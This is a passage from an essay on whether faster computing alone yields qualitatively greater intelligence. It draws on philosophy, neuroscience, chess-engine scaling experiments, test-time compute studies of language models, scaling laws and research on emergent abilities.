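Everitt and colleagues suggest two further replies to the dog argument. One draws on Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which examines how AI could improve on two parts of human expertise, mental simulation and pattern recognition. For example, an expert chess player sees familiar arrangements where a beginner sees separate pieces. If practice builds these mental representations, a faster learner could acquire in a week those that take a person decades, and might then understand positions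 that no living person does. This is probably the best reply, because it explains how a difference in speed could become a difference in quality. But a slower learner with the same practice would end up with the same representations, and a learner has to be capable of forming them, so more practice may not help the dog at all.

Their other reply is that brain emulation, if it becomes possible, would undermine the argument. They don't explain why, but an emulation of a person would start with human abilities, so the dog's limits wouldn't apply to it. Researchers could also edit the emulation and see what happened. Such editing would be the clever rewiring that Vinge set aside, and any new ability it produced would come from a better design.

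### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that no mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's. He gives his reasons in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. Our brains can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. Technology can extend both, because if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Even if love or mathematical insight depended on a special part of the brain, that part would work by sending signals and adjusting chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it.

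As for software, Deutsch believes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. If we lack something else, he says, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

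This last step doesn't seem to follow. Something could have an explanation that other minds understand and we can't. To rule that out, Deutsch would have to show that humans could understand every possible explanation, which is the point in dispute.

Commenters raised other objections. One was that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which nobody has, and that limited memory also limits which theories a person can entertain. A defender of Deutsch replied that we can create more memory whenever we need it. Another objection was that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. One commenter remembered knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to learn the individual steps of symbolic logic, but would not have known what the steps were for or been able to work them out again after forgetting them.

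The same problem arises in Bostrom's example, where a person with scrap paper can carry out every step of a superintelligent program and still understand nothing of what it discovers. If understanding belongs to the combination of person and paper, our ability to run any program doesn't show that we can understand everything.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a related point in *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his earlier paper. The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord had argued that ordinary computers could never create a far greater intelligence, because no Turing machine can create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answers that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class alone. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and we have no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. This doesn't refute Deutsch,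 who thinks that explaining requires the right program as well as a universal computer, but it does mean that the universality of our hardware isn't enough to support his argument. He also has to show that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing, which he offers only as a guess.

In the interview, Patel asked Deutsch whether the roughly one in five American adults with the lowest level of literacy could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except in people with brain damage, the difference is in software, including culture and what people want to learn, so these adults could learn to do it. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the fact that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues more generally that any one person can learn only a small subset of subjects and can't simply copy abilities from other people. A much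 longer life would reduce that limit, though perhaps not remove it.

Deutsch even guesses that someone could put a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. He therefore agrees with Vinge that more time isn't enough for animals, which he thinks need a different program. They disagree about whether a kind of intelligence beyond ours is possible. Deutsch thinks a human with enough time and memory could understand everything, which would leave no further leap to make. Speed alone wouldn't produce a new kind of intelligence even if Vinge is right that one is possible, but a faster human would be far more useful if Deutsch is right.

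### Neuron counts in humans and other animals

Neuron counts give some evidence about what separated us from other animals. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has spent years counting neurons in different species, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from her research group, found that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains. It has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected proportion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. But it has more neurons in total than any other primate brain. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a review of brain development, people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans.

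If our brains are essentially larger primate brains, then a change in quantity may have helped produce abilities that a gorilla wouldn't acquire in a million years. This is the best biological evidence that more hardware can lead to a qualitative leap. But the larger brain gained more neurons, not faster ones, and more neurons add parallel capacity and memory. A smaller brain can't always make up for having fewer neurons by working longer, because it may have nowhere to store what it needs.

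Having more neurons doesn't by itself make an animal more intelligent either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That left only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

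The layout of the cortex may matter as well. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old estimates by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the cortex in humans but 17 percent in chimpanzees. The same article says the human cortex as a whole is about as large as expected for a primate with a brain our size. Size and design changed together as humans evolved, so comparisons between species can't easily separate their effects, and they provide almost no evidence about the effect of speed.

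### Are smarter people faster?

Psychologists have known for over a century that people with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites an analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants that confirmed the link. It also notes that training people to process information faster doesn't improve their performance on other tests, which suggests that speed may not be what causes the higher scores.

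Schirner and colleagues found an important exception in their own study. They analysed results from 1,176 people who had taken a test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other sixteen. The researchers compared times on each puzzle separately, because better solvers get further into the test and would otherwise look slow just for attempting harder questions.

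They then built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. When activity in different regions was less synchronised, the models' decision circuits settled on an answer quickly and made more mistakes. More synchrony gave the circuits longer to combine evidence. This is a plausible explanation of why good solvers take their time, but the link in real people was weak, with a correlation of only 0.13 between a related measure of brain activity and the time people took to answer. Guessing may also explain part of the result. The puzzles are multiple choice, so weaker solvers may have got some hard questions right with quick, lucky guesses.

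The test is fairly close to the one Finney proposed in 1997. Even without a time limit, people differed widely in how many puzzles they solved. This result supports his view that time alone doesn't make up for differences in ability, but it isn't conclusive, because participants could stop thinking whenever they liked and the test ended after five wrong answers in a row.

A better test of whether speed causes intelligence is to change people's speed and see whether their scores change. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tried this with nicotine absorbed through the skin, without volunteers or staff knowing who had received it. Their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports no significant effect on intelligence test scores. They suggest that some feature of brain structure makes people both faster and more intelligent. But the experiment was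 small and could easily have missed a modest benefit, since the result was close to significance (p = 0.078).

An earlier experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, did find that people scored higher on a hard pattern test after smoking. But participants knew whether they were smoking, so their expectations may have affected the result. Nicotine also changes mental speed only slightly, so even a perfect version of either experiment couldn't show what a thousandfold increase would do.

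## Giving a fixed program more computing: games and language models

Researchers can speed up a person's thinking only slightly, if at all, but they can give a computer program the equivalent of a huge speedup. They leave the program unchanged, let it take more steps on each answer, and measure how much the answers improve. They don't need a faster machine, because running the program for longer has the same effect if there is enough memory. Chess has the longest record of such experiments. Experiments with language models are much more recent but cover far more kinds of problem.

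### Elo ratings and looking ahead

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a player who is 400 points ahead should be ten times more likely to win. If draws count as half a point, a player who is d points ahead can expect to score a fraction

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

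of the available points. A lead of 200 points gives about 76 percent and a lead of 14 points gives 52 percent. Only differences matter, so a rating means little outside the group of players it comes from.

A chess program looks ahead at possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. A ply is one move by one player. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simple example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four plies ahead then means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six plies means a million. A machine a hundred times faster can therefore look only two plies further ahead in the same time. Real programs skip most of the bad moves, which reduces the computing needed for each extra ply, but the total still multiplies with each one.

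### Does each doubling help less?

By 1978, researchers were comparing the strength of chess programs with their computing power. A more direct test in 1982 played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other, each looking a different number of moves ahead. Each extra ply (one move by one player) added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain showed no sign of declining. In a 1994 test, the program Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points per doubling in speed over nine successive doublings.

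*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviewed these early tests and concluded that they had used too few games. In the Belle experiment, each pair of versions played only 20 games. By Heinz's formula, a 75 percent score over 20 games is compatible with a true lead of about 40 to 480 points, so a large decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

Heinz then ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Looking seven plies ahead instead of six added 169 rating points, but looking twelve ahead instead of eleven added only 84. The decline was statistically significant. As the depth increased, the deeper version still lost about a tenth of its games, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent and its draws rose from 30 to 52 percent. Part of the decline may come from the game itself. Most experts think perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so two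 nearly perfect players will draw even if one is much faster.

The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* covers a wider range. It describes repeatedly halving the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a leading free program from 2016, and playing each version against the next slower one. Selected results are below.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Gain from 16 times more computing |
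|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 899 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 403 |
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 97 |

The last doubling added 14 points, but the figures near the top of the range are uncertain, partly because the author played only 100 games for some of them. In a reply to a reader, the author also noted that an older program, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around 1 million.

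Stockfish's developers found a bigger gain in their own tests, which they list on a page called *Useful data*. One version of the program, given eight times as much time as an identical opponent, won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. That is a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling of time.

The choice of openings may explain some of the disagreement. In the developers' slower games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 from openings that favour one side, but only 72 points stronger from more ordinary openings, which lead to many more draws. The gain from extra computing seems to shrink as programs get stronger, but nobody can give a single figure for how fast.

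A chess program from September 2026 shows the same pattern. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural network that plays at 1,658 Elo when it picks a move without looking ahead. With 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, it reaches 3,251, a gain of 1,593 points. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of those points.

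### More processors and more memory

The Stockfish developers also compared parallel capacity with serial speed. Running eight threads, or streams of calculation, side by side made the program 179 points stronger than running one. Letting a single thread run eight times longer added 218 points. The extra threads therefore gave about 82 percent of the gain from the extra time, which is good for a task that is hard to divide, since the result of one line of play often lets the program skip another.

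Memory limits how much a program can do with its speed. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already examined so that it doesn't have to examine them again. When the developers cut this table from 64 megabytes to 1, the program lost 48 rating points in fast games. In games four times as long, it lost about 94 points from the same cut, because it examined more positions and had to discard more of them.

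### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of success through speed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the machine used 480 special-purpose chess chips and searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match. In a three-minute search, it could examine every line of play to about 12 plies, and some lines much further.

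But Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996 by four points to two, and that version already searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The team concluded that the machine's search was acceptable and spent the "vast majority" of its time before the rematch on how the machine evaluated positions. The number of features the machine checked rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000. The team chose some of the new features in response to mistakes the machine had made against Kasparov and in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

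Thompson and colleagues quote the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed. The 1997 machine was 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, so the extra speed would be worth roughly 20 to 80 points. Judging by the match scores, Deep Blue performed about 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and 60 points above him in 1997, an improvement of 180. Six games per match are far too few to measure this reliably, and Kasparov may not have played equally well in both matches. Still, these figures are not evidence that the improvement came mainly from speed.

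Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, calls speed "secondary", though still important. The designers could in theory have made the chips much faster but thought this too risky in the time they had. The hardware also let the team add chess knowledge without slowing the search. In ordinary software, checking more features of a position takes longer and leaves less time for looking ahead, but Deep Blue's chips took the same time however many features the team used.

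Kurzweil's claim that Kasparov lost to the doubling of computer power is therefore about half right. With the methods of the 1990s, a machine a hundred times slower would have been about 400 rating points weaker by the team's own rule, and would almost certainly have lost. But the machine that lost the first match already had most of the winning machine's speed.

The longer history of computer chess looks more favourable to Kurzweil. Thompson and colleagues compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing went with a rating 242 points higher, or about 73 points per doubling. In the board game Go, a tenfold increase went with a rating 246 points higher. They found that computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and attributed the rest to other causes, such as better algorithms. This probably overstates the effect of computing, because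 programmers improved their methods over the same six decades and a statistical comparison can't easily separate two causes that grew together. Separating them requires running a new program on old hardware or giving an old program more time.

### AlphaZero and new programs on old computers

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, showed how well a program can play with much less searching. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates the final result. The search uses both to concentrate on promising moves and quickly drop the others. DeepMind gave the network no chess knowledge except the rules, and it learned by playing against itself for about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

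*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about a ten-thousandth as many positions. According to chess24, Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero's time fell to a thirtieth of Stockfish's.

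AlphaZero's result against Stockfish is strong evidence that choosing which positions to examine can matter more than examining many. But AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computing. Evaluating a position with its large neural network took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's method did, and AlphaZero ran on four chips built for that purpose. Stockfish couldn't have used those chips, so the two programs couldn't have played on equal hardware.

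How much a program gains from extra time also depends on its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) found that AlphaZero's strength rose more with thinking time than Stockfish's did. On slow machines, traditional chess programs seem to have the advantage. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that they adapt better to old hardware than neural-network programs do.

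That post was mainly about how well old computers could have played chess with today's methods. It estimated that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary home computer chip from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings*, by the same author, measured processor speeds more directly and moved the estimated date to 1997, still about nine years before home computers reached that level. The author warns that matching speeds to years can be off by a factor of a few in either direction.

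On a Pentium III from 1999, Stockfish 8 examines about 127,000 positions per second, a thousandth of Deep Blue's average. By the ratings in the same post, it would play at around 3,250 with 22 seconds per move, compared with roughly 2,900 for Deep Blue. Computers and people are rated against different groups of players, so the size of this gap isn't reliable. But better programming probably made up for most or all of the thousandfold difference in speed.

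The Stockfish developers measured the value of better programming by finding how much extra time an older version needs to match a newer one. In fast games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17. In slower games, they estimate that it needs 16 times as much. They tested only up to eight times, at which the older version was still 46 points behind in games from unbalanced openings. In this range, an old program needs a larger multiple of the new program's computing to match it when both have more time.

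### Trading training for search

A program that learns a game can use computing both during training and during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far computing in one stage can replace computing in the other. He chose Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, because changing the board's size changes the game's difficulty. He trained about 200 networks with his own version of AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training, and made the copies play each other.

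On the largest board, a program could match one trained with ten times the compute by searching about 15 times as much, but only within limits. As Jones gave any one trained copy more search, its strength followed an S-curve, and the weaker copies levelled off well below perfect play in the range he tested, up to 512 positions per move.

Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggests this is because training has to prepare the program for every position that might come up, while search deals only with the one on the board. For a single important game, searching 15 times more may take almost no computing compared with training for ten times longer, but extra training is more likely to be worthwhile if the program will run millions of times.

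Jones found that strength rose smoothly with computing, and a program with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Before he ran the experiment, he didn't know whether strength would instead jump at some level of computing, which might have been a sign that the program had learned a key idea.

The same odds come from a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other is twice as likely to win. This suggests that extra computing may just give a program more chances to find a good strategy among those it could already find. Jones cautions that the matching odds could be a coincidence, and that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

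The chess experiments show no jump either. The steepest gains come at the lowest levels of computing, where a program starts detecting simple threats it had missed. A steady rise can still look sudden because people notice the moment a program passes the best human player. A slower machine running the same program would find the same moves given more time, so none of these gains is a qualitative leap by the unlimited-time test.

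### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each. It can use more computing in two main ways. In serial reasoning, it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step can build on earlier ones. This helps for the same reason that writing down partial results helps a person multiply large numbers. In parallel sampling, it makes many separate attempts at the same question. The attempts can run at the same time, but none can use the results of the others.

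If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a right answer, and 500 have a more than 99 percent chance. The user still has to identify the right answer. A programmer can run tests on each piece of code, and a mathematician can use a program that checks proofs, but someone who asks for medical advice has no such check.

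When there's no way to recognise a right answer, the usual approach is to run the model many times and take its most common answer. This fails when one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time. With a few attempts, the most common answer may be right by luck, but with a thousand it will almost certainly be wrong.

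Two studies from 2024 made these methods prominent. In one, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried repeated sampling on real software bugs. An open model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56 percent at least once, more than the best system of the time managed in a single attempt. But on problems without an automatic check, methods for choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after a few hundred samples, even though the samples included a right answer to more and more of the problems.

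In the other study, Snell, Lee and colleagues looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They found that choosing the method according to a question's difficulty could use compute more than four times as effectively as sampling many answers and picking the best. On questions where a small model already had some success, extra inference compute could help more than using a model 14 times larger. On the hardest questions it helped very little, and additional training was a better use of the compute.

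The formula explains much of this pattern. If a model gets a question right once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will almost certainly get it right at least once in 10,000. To a user with a good checker, this can look like a new ability. If the chance is one in 10⁵⁰, though, making the machine a million times faster makes no noticeable difference. In principle a model can produce almost any text, like the simple program that writes out every possible proof, so its chance is rarely exactly zero. Training makes the useful answers likely enough to find. Longer reasoning can do more than repeated sampling because it can raise p, but only if the model uses the additional steps well.

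### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra steps sometimes make a model's answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including leading ones of the time from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks designed to show this. In one task, the model has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two, an apple and an orange, but the question also includes some irrelevant statements about probability.

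The researchers ran two tests of the effect of reasoning length. In the first, they told a model how much to reason or set a limit. In the second, they set no limit, took five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning in both tests. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 to 30 percent on questions with five distracting statements, but only in the second test.

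When a model chooses how long to reason, it may write more because it has already gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused the mistake. The first test is therefore a better check on whether more reasoning does harm. R1 showed no such decline in that test, but Claude Opus 4 did. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 would consider the simple answer, then go back to the irrelevant numbers and try to use them, which may explain the decline.

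OpenAI's o3 was less distracted by irrelevant numbers, but when the researchers worded the simple counting question to resemble a famous paradox, o3 tended to treat it as a difficult problem. It did better when they added more distracting statements, perhaps because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

In another task, models had to predict grades from data that included misleading clues. Some began with sensible assumptions but shifted towards the misleading clues as they reasoned for longer. A few worked examples largely fixed the problem by giving the models information they had lacked and couldn't get from more reasoning.

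These results don't show that long reasoning is usually harmful, because the researchers designed the tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned, and Gema and colleagues describe additional inference compute as a promising way to improve models. But their results refute the assumption that a fixed model given more steps will do at least as well as before. A chess program normally keeps its best move until it finds a better one, but a language model isn't guaranteed to keep its best answer, because everything it writes, including its mistakes, becomes part of the input for its next step.

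### Training a model to use more reasoning

Reasoning models usually run for longer than earlier models, and their developers have also trained them to use the extra length, typically by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. People often cite the success of these models as evidence that extra thinking time makes AI more capable, but only the longer running time is a test of speed.

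*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that whether longer reasoning helped a model answer questions about sound recordings depended on how the model had been trained. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After standard reinforcement learning, accuracy went up and down with length but showed no clear benefit. When the training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 percent.

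With an added penalty for unnecessary reasoning, the peak rose slightly, to 77.1 percent, and came at about 35 to 40 tokens, roughly two sentences. A faster computer would have let the original model reach its worse answers sooner. The new training made longer reasoning useful, but the model still did best when it stopped fairly early.

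## Giving a learning system more computing

Giving a finished chess program or language model more time to run doesn't change the program, but training does. During training, a learning rule uses examples to adjust a neural network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Even if the learning rule stays the same, more training compute produces different parameters and therefore a different program, which may do things the earlier one couldn't have done at any speed.

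Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict text. The network reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The learning rule then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. To predict well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, although nobody programs these in.

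### Does more training count as speed alone?

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6ND operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard recipe called Chinchilla scaling, in which developers increase parameters and text in equal proportion. With a hundred times as much compute, they train a network ten times larger on ten times as much text.

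So more than the hardware has to grow. The larger network needs more memory, and the extra text contains information that the smaller one wasn't trained on. The claim that speed alone is enough rules out better data. Read strictly, that claim would limit the faster machine to training on the same text repeatedly, which soon stops helping.

A looser reading allows more text of the same kind. Even then, a slower computer with enough memory would eventually produce the same trained model, so by the unlimited-time test there is no qualitative leap. But a computer that performs a trillion operations per second would need about 79,000 years to train Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022).

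If we compare the trained models instead of the computers, the larger one often does have new abilities, because running a small model for longer doesn't teach it what the larger one learned in training. This is the best case for crediting new abilities to hardware. With a fixed learning rule and a realistic amount of time, a faster machine can produce a program that a slower one won't.

### Scaling laws

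A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how well a network will perform from the resources that went into training it. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

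Gundlach and colleagues used E = 1.9 and found α = 0.093 for transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Ten times more compute therefore leaves 10^(−0.093), or 81 percent, of the reducible loss. A model with a loss of 2.9 typically gives the right token a probability of about 5.5 percent. A thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 2.43 and raise that probability to 8.8 percent. A million times more would raise it to 11.3 percent, and no amount of compute would raise it above 15 percent.

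Much of the remaining loss presumably comes from tokens that are hard to predict without knowing a fact or following an argument, so the small improvement in loss from a million-fold increase in computing can go with a large improvement in ability.

The exponent also varies between studies. Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed the Chinchilla recipe, got 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute with that exponent and about 1,700 times more with the lower one.

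Wei and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities* that such curves have held over more than seven powers of ten. Recently, though, the loss of OpenAI's models has started to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse the company's figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of its own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast. More compute, better methods, or training data that happens to resemble the test code could each cause this, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the acceleration is due to hardware.

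Pretraining loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found a similar difference across the industry. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering.

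### The bitter lesson and Schmidhuber's forecast

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for relying on more computing. He argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that can use more and more computation. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and simpler methods that used more computing overtook them. In the 1970s, for example, statistical models that used more computation and less built-in knowledge outperformed speech-recognition systems based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing they get.

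Each winning approach in Sutton's essay was also a new method, although people often cite the essay as an argument for better hardware. He advises researchers on which methods to invent, given that computing will get cheaper. The essay even counts against the claim that speed alone is enough, because a program with hand-written rules gains little from a faster machine. His chess example is also less clear-cut than he suggests, since Deep Blue's team spent most of its time before the 1997 rematch improving the machine's chess knowledge.

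The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber came closer to crediting hardware alone. In his paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2006), he expected computers to be at least a million times faster by 2031. He thought many tasks that were hard at the time would then become easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms", including much of the pattern recognition and control work that people did in factories. He thought this had already begun. In his view, Kasparov lost to a fast computer with a fairly standard algorithm, and speech recognition had started to work on personal computers mainly because they had become a thousand times more powerful in a decade.

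But Schmidhuber limited the forecast to "many tasks". His prediction that machines would outdo most people in many commercially useful fields also depended on progress in theory and learning algorithms, which he was confident would keep up.

His forecast did well for images, though language is a harder test. AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the current AI boom, was largely a 1980s design that its creators trained on graphics processors.

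### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. A family of Google models needed about 10²³. Writing out intermediate steps before answering also helped only models above roughly that scale.

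The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because the network reads text in only one direction. PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later beat chance with about eight times as much training compute. The developers' explanation was plausible but turned out to be wrong, since more scale was enough without a new design idea.

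Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the answer has L digits. If the digits are roughly independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

p^L.

When a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score on whole answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. The model improves steadily at individual digits, but its score rises suddenly on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

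They tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

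This explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated the comparison on two broad exams using the probability the model gave to the right option, which can change gradually. Performance still stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then it began to improve.

Later work suggests that chance makes the pattern hard to interpret. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that networks of the same size can split into two groups, one that masters a task and one that fails, depending on the random parameters from which training starts. The share of networks that succeed rises gradually with size, but someone who trains only one network of each size may see a sudden breakthrough. The split also appears under gradual scoring.

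Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside the network. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which sets how much every token draws on earlier ones. The researchers trained small language models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each size, and tested whether they could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but every model in the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned sooner on average.

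Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, some attention heads shifted from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the tokens that mattered. To test whether this shift caused the jump, the researchers took the last copy before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did.

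Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task where they knew the right pattern in advance. When they nudged the heads towards that pattern at the start of training, the network learned almost immediately. The right design could therefore replace a long search by training. More compute and larger networks made training more likely to find the pattern without help.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use the word for sudden jumps and also for any ability that nobody deliberately trained. It now seems clear that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the 2022 jumps, but that networks do acquire some abilities abruptly. Suddenness matters less to the speed-alone claim than it seems to, because even an ability that develops gradually over a thousand-fold increase in training can be one that the smallest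 model lacks however long it runs.

### How much comes from computing and how much from methods?

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers can measure this progress by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed target falls over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used AlexNet's accuracy on images as the target and found that the compute needed to match it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. The method can only track targets that some network has already reached, so it probably understates the progress that first made an ability possible.

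*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted formulas to hundreds of past models and attributed to better methods whatever improvement the growth in compute and data didn't explain. It estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew by about seven powers of ten over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, methods account for 4.3 of the combined 11.3 powers of ten, or 38 percent.

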